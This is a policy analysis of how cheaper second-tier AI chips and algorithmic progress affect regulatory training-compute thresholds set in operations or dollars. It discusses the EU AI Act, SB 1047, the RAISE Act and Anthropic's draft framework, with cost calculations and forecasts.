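Patel and colleagues concluded that AMD's MI300X cost less to own than Nvidia's chips but delivered less training per dollar with AMD's public software. With unreleased software from AMD's engineers, it delivered more. Few customers could have relied on that software, because it took about five hours to build and AMD had not finished testing it. Even the results on AMD's earlier custom software had required months of help from several AMD teams, whereas the testers ran into no Nvidia bugs.

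AMD did much better in later tests. Its MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 in the 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit their own training times (Genkina, *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*). Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), an agency's summary of the June 2026 results, put the MI355X within 5% to 6% of the B200 on the main language-model tests. At the July rents, a job that took 6% longer on the MI355X than on the B200 would still cost 36% less.

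AMD's MLPerf results are good evidence for small training jobs. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes entries in three tests: fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, training an 8-billion-parameter model, and training an image generator. Only the image generator ran on more than one server, and AMD calls that its first multi-server entry in the benchmark. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Nvidia entered all seven tests and was fastest in each, using 8,192 chips for one based on a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Vendors tune their entries carefully, so an ordinary customer should expect lower speeds from either company's chips.

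The start-up Zyphra has trained a model, ZAYA1, entirely on AMD chips and networking. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for AMD, report in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* that ZAYA1 performs about as well as Google's Gemma3-12B. They consider AMD's platform mature enough for competitive large-scale training. They achieved this performance by fitting the model to the hardware. They searched for the matrix sizes that AMD's MI300X chip multiplies fastest and rounded the model's dimensions to match. Because AMD's chips are connected by separate links, they also either spread work over all eight chips in a server or kept it on one. But ZAYA1 uses only 760 million parameters per token, so it would need more than 2,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Its success is therefore weak evidence that AMD's network can support a run of that size.

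SemiAnalysis at first gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia, but in July 2026 Shan and colleagues gave it a great chance, provided that AMD solves its production problems and gives its own engineers enough chips to test software on. The MI455X may set AMD's software back for a while, because it uses a different instruction set from the MI355X and AMD has to rewrite and retest much of its code.

### Large models on Ascend chips

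Huawei's own researchers have reported the most detailed results for Ascend. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 chips. The team's first setup used about 4,000 chips at 18.9% utilisation. They simulated around 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the hardware, rearranged how the chips communicate, and moved data out of memory when it was not needed. Utilisation rose to 30.0%, which cuts the cost of each operation by 37%. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative improvement from similar changes to a smaller model.

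Few customers know the chips as well as Huawei does, so a newcomer would probably get closer to 18.9% of peak speed. At that level, an Ascend cluster would have to cost less than half as much as an Nvidia cluster with the same peak speed running at 40% for training to be cheaper.

Other developers have had mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, Reuters reported in 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. If the report is right, Ascend chips have already handled a training run at about two-thirds of the European threshold. eWeek's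 *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* reports that Z.ai itself announced it had trained a smaller model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend servers.

In June 2026 a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to a Shenzhen government statement cited in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training follows the main training run and usually takes far less computation. Feng (2026) wrote at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but still struggling with training.

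DeepSeek plans to try again in 2027, using the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its V5 model (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). That will be a better test of the chips than any of Huawei's papers, because DeepSeek has trained leading models on Nvidia hardware and can compare the two. But DeepSeek cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so its choice of Ascend would not prove that Ascend is cheaper.

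### Running models is easier than training them

Second-tier chips do better at inference (running a finished model) than at training. A copy of the model usually fits on one server or a few, so a slow network between servers matters less. If a server fails, the operator can send its requests to another, whereas one failed chip can stop an entire training run. Large memory also helps, since the chips have to hold the model and a record of each conversation.

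In Signal65's tests, the MI355X produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200. It was 14% slower on one of the three models, but its lower rental price more than made up for that. Signal65 ran the AMD tests at TensorWave, a cloud company in which AMD has invested. SemiAnalysis found more mixed results in August 2026. In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the MI355X comes close to the B200 when each server handles few requests and falls behind when it handles many. Ascend chips are also in commercial use. DeepSeek runs its V4.1 Flash model on them and has published the code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

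Cheap inference can still lower the cost of reaching a training threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to generate large numbers of attempts, then learns from the best ones. Making synthetic training data is also inference, and it counts towards the EU's threshold. A developer could do the main training run on Nvidia chips and the inference on cheaper ones.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

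Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are used much more for training than AMD's or Huawei's chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and that month Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Amazon advertises Trainium2 as 30% to 40% better value than the Nvidia servers it was renting out at the time.

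Nvidia's hardware isn't necessary to train frontier models. But Google and Amazon design their chips, networks and data centres together, and Anthropic has enough engineers to write software for each. A start-up that rents a few hundred TPUs gets the hardware without that support, and also pays Google's markup.

### Nvidia's prices and the limits of supply

Competition has done little to lower the prices most developers pay for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, and rental prices rose in 2026 even though AMD had a strong rival on the market. Scarcity has affected prices far more. One index put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026, less than half the on-demand price of AMD's supposedly cheap alternative in July. These are different kinds of price, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

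Cloud companies keep a good part of the margin. In July the B200 rented on demand for four times SemiAnalysis' estimate of what it costs to own, and the MI355X for just over three times. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists inflated rental prices among the problems with AMD's chips.

The largest AI companies do get concessions, often in shares. AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta stock that could be worth about 105% of what they pay for its chips, according to Shan and colleagues. The two companies receive all of the stock only if they buy enough computing power and AMD's share price reaches $600. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to move to TPUs. The saving came through Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. Smaller developers have no such bargaining power. Nvidia has also responded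 by improving its products. After AMD announced the MI455X, Nvidia demanded faster memory for Rubin, which brought Rubin's bandwidth to 22 terabytes a second, compared with 23.3 for AMD's chip.

High-bandwidth memory is among the things in short supply. AMD's MI455X needs twelve stacks of it, while Nvidia's Rubin needs eight. AMD also relies on the most advanced process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips too. Shan and colleagues think AMD dropped a second, slower bank of memory from the design because supply is tight. They also say production of AMD's new racks has started slowly. Each rack needs more than 550 extra chips to boost signals that would otherwise fade in the cables.

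Export rules keep Huawei from using the best foreign factories. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of its Ascend 950 processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sells the weaker ones as slower versions of the chip. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has conceded it cannot meet demand.

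AMD's discount was still 40% in July despite short supply, but the shortage limits how many developers can use it. A training run of 10^25 operations over three months would take about 1,700 MI355X chips at 30% utilisation, and a run of 10^26 would take about 17,000. A well-funded start-up could get 1,700 chips, but a developer seeking 17,000 would be competing with companies such as Microsoft and Meta. AMD also has little reason to cut its prices while it can sell everything it makes.

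## What does cheaper computing do to thresholds set in operations or in dollars?

Cheaper computing lets more developers train models above a threshold set in operations, and it brings some training runs below a threshold set in dollars. But with the same methods and data, a model trained with 10^26 operations is just as capable and as dangerous whether the training costs $50 million or $200 million.

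### More developers above the same line

Heim and Koessler list cheaper hardware only as a reason to raise a threshold, whereas better algorithms can justify moving it either way. When prices fall, a limit of 10^26 operations stays as closely linked to risk as before, but the cost of the rule grows. The rule starts to cover developers with less money, who find the duties harder to afford, and the regulator has more developers to supervise.

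Price does affect risk in one way, by changing how many companies can train a given model. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to consider how many malicious actors there are and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. If fifty companies can train a model that only five could train before, the chance that at least one of them is careless or malicious goes up, even though each model is no more dangerous.

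In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can get better performance for the same money. They expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

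A developer with $50 million to spend on a training run can afford about 3.6 × 10^25 operations at the baseline price of $2 per H100-hour. If each dollar buys 49% more computation every year, as in Epoch AI's recent estimate, the same budget pays for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations after three years, which is over the American threshold. Over the same period, a rival with $650 million goes from 4.6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 operations, still 13 times as many as the first developer.

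As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. By the time a smaller developer reaches 10^26 operations, the leaders will have worked with models of that size for years, and regulators should know more about the dangers. That could justify lighter duties for latecomers. The argument is weaker when a model has abilities that stay dangerous however familiar they are, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

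The leading AI developers may get most of the benefit of cheaper chips for now. Patel (2026), the head of SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Dylan Patel* that Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If so, a smaller developer may not find enough chips at a price it can afford for a run of 10^26 operations, and runs of this size will come within reach of smaller developers more slowly than hardware prices suggest.

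### How many models will pass each threshold?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's counts of publicly available models in April 2025.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
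| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In the median forecast, about half of the models above the European threshold will also be above the American one by then, up from about one in fifteen in April 2025.

Kumar and Manning started from the total computation the world will use for AI and combined two estimates of its growth. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a 2024 analysis by Dean projected that all AI computation would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, a choice they admit is subjective, and got about 4.1-fold a year.

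They then assumed that 40% of this computation would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models, experiments and other uses. They also assumed that the largest training run would use between 5% and 50% of all the training compute spent on released models. In past years it had mostly used between 10% and 50%. At most two developers can train at the largest run's scale if that run takes half of the total, and at most 20 can if it takes 5%.

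Finally, the simulation divides the remaining compute among smaller models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of the year's training compute. The simulation adds models of each size until it has used up the compute available for that size, then counts the models above each threshold.

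Cheaper or faster chips drive only part of this forecast. Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold yearly growth in computation combines a 1.35-fold rise in the number of AI chips, a 1.65-fold rise in their efficiency and a 1.5-fold rise in the share of them that AI developers use. Without the efficiency gains, computation would still roughly double every year. Second-tier vendors contribute mainly by adding to the number of chips, the slowest-growing of the three factors. Most of the new models above each threshold would come from companies buying more hardware and using more of it for AI.

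The number of models the law covers may also differ from the forecast. The EU doesn't regulate a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and image and video generators may fall outside its definition of general-purpose AI. But Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train, so the median forecasts are probably too low, especially for models far behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning also warned that companies modifying other developers' models could add to the total, though the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models has since made that less likely.

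The counts so far are consistent with the forecast. If the number of models above 10^26 grew at a constant percentage rate from 2 in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028, it would have been about seven in mid-2026, when Crowell & Moring wrote of a handful. It would reach about 30 at the end of 2027, which matches the projection the firm cites. For the European threshold, the same method gives about 65 models at the end of 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were about to cross it, which is also consistent with the forecast. These are loose checks, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

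One sign that growth may be slower is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, according to a company disclosure discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing computation among models of different sizes as they had before 2024. If leading companies can improve their models without much larger training runs, fewer models will pass 10^26 than the forecast implies.

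Kumar and Manning forecast how many models there will be, which helps a regulator plan its staff. They did not forecast how many developers will make them, which a legislature worried about small companies would need to know. The increase from 30 models to 165 could come from a dozen large companies releasing new versions every few months, or from a hundred start-ups with one model each. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay at 14 to 16 a year, so most of the growth comes from models further behind the frontier.

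### The fight over 10^25 in Washington

In October 2026, the reach of a fixed compute threshold became part of a political dispute in the United States. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected the next day that the bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

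Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks compared the proposed threshold with the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models, a hundred times as many. He argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, which would favor the established companies.

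Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 operations. At the past year's chip rental prices, that costs between $10 million and $32 million. Some of the duties Anthropic proposes would also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. These include a risk report every six months, a security program and regular examination by an outside evaluator.

Anthropic (2026) recommended in its *Advanced AI Framework* that the duties cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation. A start-up that passed 10^25 operations with a $14 million training run but had modest revenue would have no duties.

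Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of this framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company-size test therefore probably carries over into the bill, though this isn't certain, because Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. If the test does carry over, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration, at least for now.

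The table applies the framework, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to four invented companies that all sell in both Europe and California.

| Company | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model at 2 × 10^25, $40 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with a model at 1.2 × 10^26, $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Transparency and incident reports | Not covered |
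| New laboratory with a model at 1.2 × 10^26, no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Transparency and incident reports | Fully covered |
| Software company with a model at 2 × 10^25, $700 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered | Fully covered |

Sacks's objection fits European law better than Anthropic's framework, because the EU applies its threshold of 10^25 operations regardless of company size. The objection still applies somewhat to the framework in the case of the software company, which is far from the frontier but earns enough to be covered. More companies will be in that position as the AI market grows, because the revenue limit rises only with inflation.

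Anthropic had addressed the worry about start-ups before Sacks raised it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told WIRED about a similar limit of $500 million in revenue, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." But a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, and WIRED thought a handful of promising start-ups could meet such thresholds. A company that can raise and spend that much is new, but it isn't too small to pay an evaluator.

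The comparison with 10^27 operations is also less informative than it seems. If most of this year's Claude models used no more than 10^26, a limit at 10^26 would miss many of them, including some that Anthropic describes as having advanced the frontier. Anthropic chose 10^25 for its framework based on how much computing it thinks is needed to train a potentially dangerous model, so how far the leading developers have moved beyond that level doesn't affect whether it is the right one.

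Most critics of the leaked bill thought it too weak, and one of their complaints matters for the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal law replaced them and exempted smaller companies, the second company in the table would no longer have to publish transparency reports or report incidents. A bill that lowers the compute threshold tenfold could therefore leave some developers of very large models with fewer obligations. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

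Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, keeps the threshold at 10^26. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that this draft, unlike the state laws, includes a revenue test in its definition of a "frontier developer". Small companies would be exempt under this draft too, however large their models.

Bargaining heavily influenced the revenue thresholds. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents.

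### The $1.42 test

A threshold set in dollars has the opposite problem, because models fall out of its scope as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed on September 29, 2024, paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million. Developers would have valued their computing at average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2026, the $100 million would have risen each year with inflation.

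An H100 at 40% utilisation needs about 70.2 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, by the formula used earlier for the cost of a run. Dividing $100 million by those hours gives the price at which the dollar limit begins to matter:

$100 million ÷ 70.2 million hours ≈ $1.42 an hour

At prices above $1.42 an hour, any run of more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar test makes no difference. At lower prices, a run can slightly exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because it costs less than $100 million. At $1 an hour, a developer could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

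The break-even price depends on the chip, the arithmetic and the engineers' skill. The table compares it with some rents from earlier sections.

| Chip and arithmetic | Utilisation | Break-even price per hour | Actual price per hour | Would 10^26 operations cost over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | $1.07 | $2.74 (October 2026) | Yes |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $1.42 | $2.74 (October 2026) | Yes |
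| H100, 16-bit | 50% | $1.78 | $2.74 (October 2026) | Yes |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | $2.85 | $2.74 (October 2026) | No |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | $3.24 | $7.80 (July 2026) | Yes |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | $6.48 | $7.80 (July 2026) | Yes |
| MI355X, 16-bit | 40% | $3.60 | $4.71 (July 2026) | Yes |
| MI355X, 8-bit | 40% | $7.20 | $4.71 (July 2026) | No |

Few runs do all their arithmetic in 8 bits, so those rows are extreme cases. Still, a developer using AMD's chips has a lot of room below the dollar threshold. At the July rental price, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on the MI355X would cost about $65 million at 40% utilisation and $87 million at 30%.

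The test can exempt a team because it uses its chips more efficiently. In October 2025 a typical one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations would have cost $119 million for a team with 40% utilisation and $95 million for a team with 50%. The first team would have been covered and the second exempt, even if their models were identical. If anything, a regulator should expect more from the team that makes better use of its chips.

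H100 rents came close to $1.42. In the same month, the cheapest quarter of one-year contracts cost $1.45 or less. At $1.45, 10^26 operations would have cost about $102 million. If SB 1047 had become law, developers with the cheapest contracts would have had a case for exemption within about a year of the governor's veto. Rents then rose well above the break-even price in 2026.

The bill had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which required the fine-tuning to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The same calculation for an H100 gives a break-even price of about 47 cents an hour, so prices could fall much further before fine-tuning that just met the operations limit cost too little to count. But the test applied only to versions of covered models, so if a new model wasn't covered because its training cost too little, its fine-tuned versions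 weren't covered either.

### Whose average price?

SB 1047 had good reason to use market prices. If it had counted what each company paid, it could have exempted the richest developers while covering start-ups that rent chips. Many of the largest developers own their chips, and by the earlier estimate, a company that does can perform 10^26 operations for about $52 million in hardware costs.

But "average market prices of cloud compute" could mean several things, and the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment. In October 2025, SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 was $2.84 an hour, at which 10^26 operations would cost $199 million. At that month's lower prices for one-year contracts, the same operations would cost $102 million, the figure a developer near the limit would prefer.

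Cheap rentals of second-tier chips would lower the average price further. Suppose 10^26 operations cost the baseline $140 million on Nvidia chips and 40% less, or $84 million, on rival chips. If rival chips supplied 10% of all computation, the average would be about $135 million. They would need to supply more than 70% to bring it below the $100 million limit. If H100s rented for $1.60 an hour, Nvidia's own price would already be near the limit, and rivals would need only a little over a quarter of the market.

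So at today's prices, second-tier vendors could not have made SB 1047 ineffective by themselves. The calculation also assumes that the average weights each vendor's price by how much computation it sells. If a developer instead took a simple average of cloud companies' listed prices, each small seller with cheap chips would count as much as Amazon.

Averaging prices by the hour creates a further distortion because chips differ in speed. If customers rented H100s at $2.50 an hour for half of all chip-hours and older, slower chips at $1 an hour for the other half, the average would be $1.75 an hour. A developer that applied this average to its H100-hours would value 10^26 operations at $123 million, although they would cost $176 million at the real H100 price. A workable law would have to name a price per operation or a price for each kind of chip.

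### Falling prices and a rising limit

Adjusting a dollar threshold for inflation makes it weaken faster. Without the adjustment, inflation would slowly lower the real value of $100 million and offset a little of the fall in computing prices. SB 1047 included the adjustment, which removed that offset. At 3% inflation, the threshold would reach about $116 million after five years, and the break-even price for an H100 would rise from $1.42 to $1.65 while rents presumably fell.

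The fall in computing prices matters much more than the adjustment. If rents followed Epoch AI's estimate for hardware, with each dollar buying 49% more computation every year after inflation, a run that costs $140 million today would drop below the limit in about ten months. At October's transaction price, the same run costs $192 million and would take about 20 months to drop below the limit, or a little over two years at the older, slower rate of 33% a year. Rents rose in 2026, so these estimates depend on the long-term trend resuming.

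Once prices pass the break-even point, the dollar test acts as an operations threshold that rises every year. Five years later, $100 million in constant dollars would buy between 4 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 operations at those two rates. This protects small developers, as a cost test is meant to. But it also exempts a model trained with 10^26 operations just when more people can afford to train one. Being cheaper to train doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack.

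The rising limit would also grow more slowly than the largest developers' training compute. If that compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold in five years, while the limit would rise sevenfold at most. The number of covered models would still grow, but more slowly than under a fixed limit of 10^26 operations.

### New York's first version

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same pair of thresholds as SB 1047, but it required computing to be valued at average published prices in the United States at the start of training. This would have kept more runs in scope than using actual transaction prices. In October 2026 the median price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour in advertisements and $2.74 in transactions, so 10^26 operations would have cost $248 million at the advertised price and $192 million at the transaction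 price.

New York's bill put its duties on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Using a combined total did not keep falling prices from weakening the bill, because only frontier models counted towards it, and each had to cost more than $100 million to qualify as one. A company could train five models at $90 million each, all above 10^26 operations, and have no duties under the bill.

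The bill also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That test had no minimum number of operations, so its scope would have changed as computing prices changed. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and at $1 it buys twice as many.

Lawmakers later dropped all these cost tests. The Illinois bill set its limit at $100 million of computing, with no operations test, so it would have covered smaller models when a chip shortage raised prices. With H100s at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, a developer would have reached the limit at 8.4 × 10^25 operations. A year later, with H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would have done so at 5.2 × 10^25.

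Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the law. Their main concern is that developers will game a single measure. A developer could stay under a compute limit by using data written by people, which is expensive but takes no computation, or under a cost limit by using data generated by a model, which is cheap but takes a great deal of computation. Staying under both limits would be much harder.

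They would also count far more costs than SB 1047 did, including those of data and discarded versions of a model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach it. They would require developers to submit an itemized account that regulators could audit.

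If a law covers any model that passes either threshold, a fall in chip prices can't exempt a model above 10^26 operations. The dollar threshold would matter mostly for projects that spend heavily on things other than computation, or in years like 2026 when the price of renting chips rises. A small developer that reached 10^26 operations on cheap chips would be covered in full, however little it spent, unless the law also had a test of company size.

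## How much do better algorithms weaken thresholds compared with cheaper chips?

Better algorithms weaken a threshold set in operations much more than cheaper chips do. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but don't change how many a model needs. Algorithmic progress, which includes better data and training methods, reduces the number of operations a given capability requires, so a new model can stay under the threshold and still match an older one that exceeded it.

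A training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million at the baseline. If operations per dollar rise by 49% a year, Epoch AI's hardware trend, the same number of operations would cost about $42 million after three years. If chip prices instead stay constant but better methods divide the operations needed by 2.8 each year, a developer could match the original model after three years for about $6.4 million. This would take 4.6 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. With both trends together, the cost would be about $1.9 million.

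### From 3 times a year to 60

The figure of 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this amounts to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over the whole period.

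The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year on updated data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Developers with the most compute often have better methods too, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that true progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

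Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another route. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

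That result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply 5-fold and 4-fold progress a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published one of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that level has fallen. A weighted average across levels gives a 60-fold fall per year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. Each level has only a few models, so a single unusual release can change the estimated rate a great deal. Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold per year from the same line of research.

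The high figure includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final run. Including them makes more sense for a threshold, because a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous capability will appear below 10^25 operations cares about the way to reproduce it with the least compute, which is often distillation.

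In February 2026, Ho's personal best guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, since developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models to test where the historical gains came from. They removed individual improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimizers, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

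The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with the size of the run. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. An extrapolation to the compute of notable models in 2023 puts the combined efficiency gain from all the improvements since 2012 at 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and quantity of data account for 88% of that gain.

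At 10^16 operations, the total gain from better algorithms over the decade could be as small as 20 times, less than the 32 times that hardware gained under Moore's law (the old rule that chips double in capacity every two years). Small developers may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms, while the largest have gained more from algorithms.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among hobbyists, gives a similar figure for small models. Entrants race to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed standard on eight H100s. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that progress on models of this kind averaged a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 with better data and better use of it. Nearly all the time saved in the contest came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster sped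 up training by a factor of only about 1.1.

None of these experiments came near a legal threshold. The largest runs in the Transformer study used around 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^25, and its conclusions about big models are extrapolated from small ones. But if the extrapolation holds, the historical rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how fast thresholds will weaken. The models that legislators had in mind when they chose 10^25 and 10^26 were already Transformers, and the better balance of size and data had been public since 2022. Because those gains came before the thresholds were set, only later gains can bring equally capable models below them.

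Scale cannot be the full explanation either. Ho points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

### How much of the fall is due to chips?

The cost of training a model to a given capability falls through both routes, and the two factors multiply. With hardware improving 1.49 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, the cost falls by 1.49 × 2.8, or about 4.2 times. Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale is:

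ln 1.49 ÷ ln 4.17 ≈ 0.40 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 28%

The table repeats this for the other estimates. The last column shows how long it would take before a capability that now needs 10^26 operations needs only 10^25.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Combined with hardware | Hardware's share | From 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | 2.4 | 46% | 4.9 years |
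| Transformer experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 35% | 3.1 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 28% | 2.2 years |
| 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 8.9 | 18% | 1.3 years |
| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 | 15 | 15% | 1 year |
| Catch-up, including distillation | 60 | 89 | 9% | 7 months |

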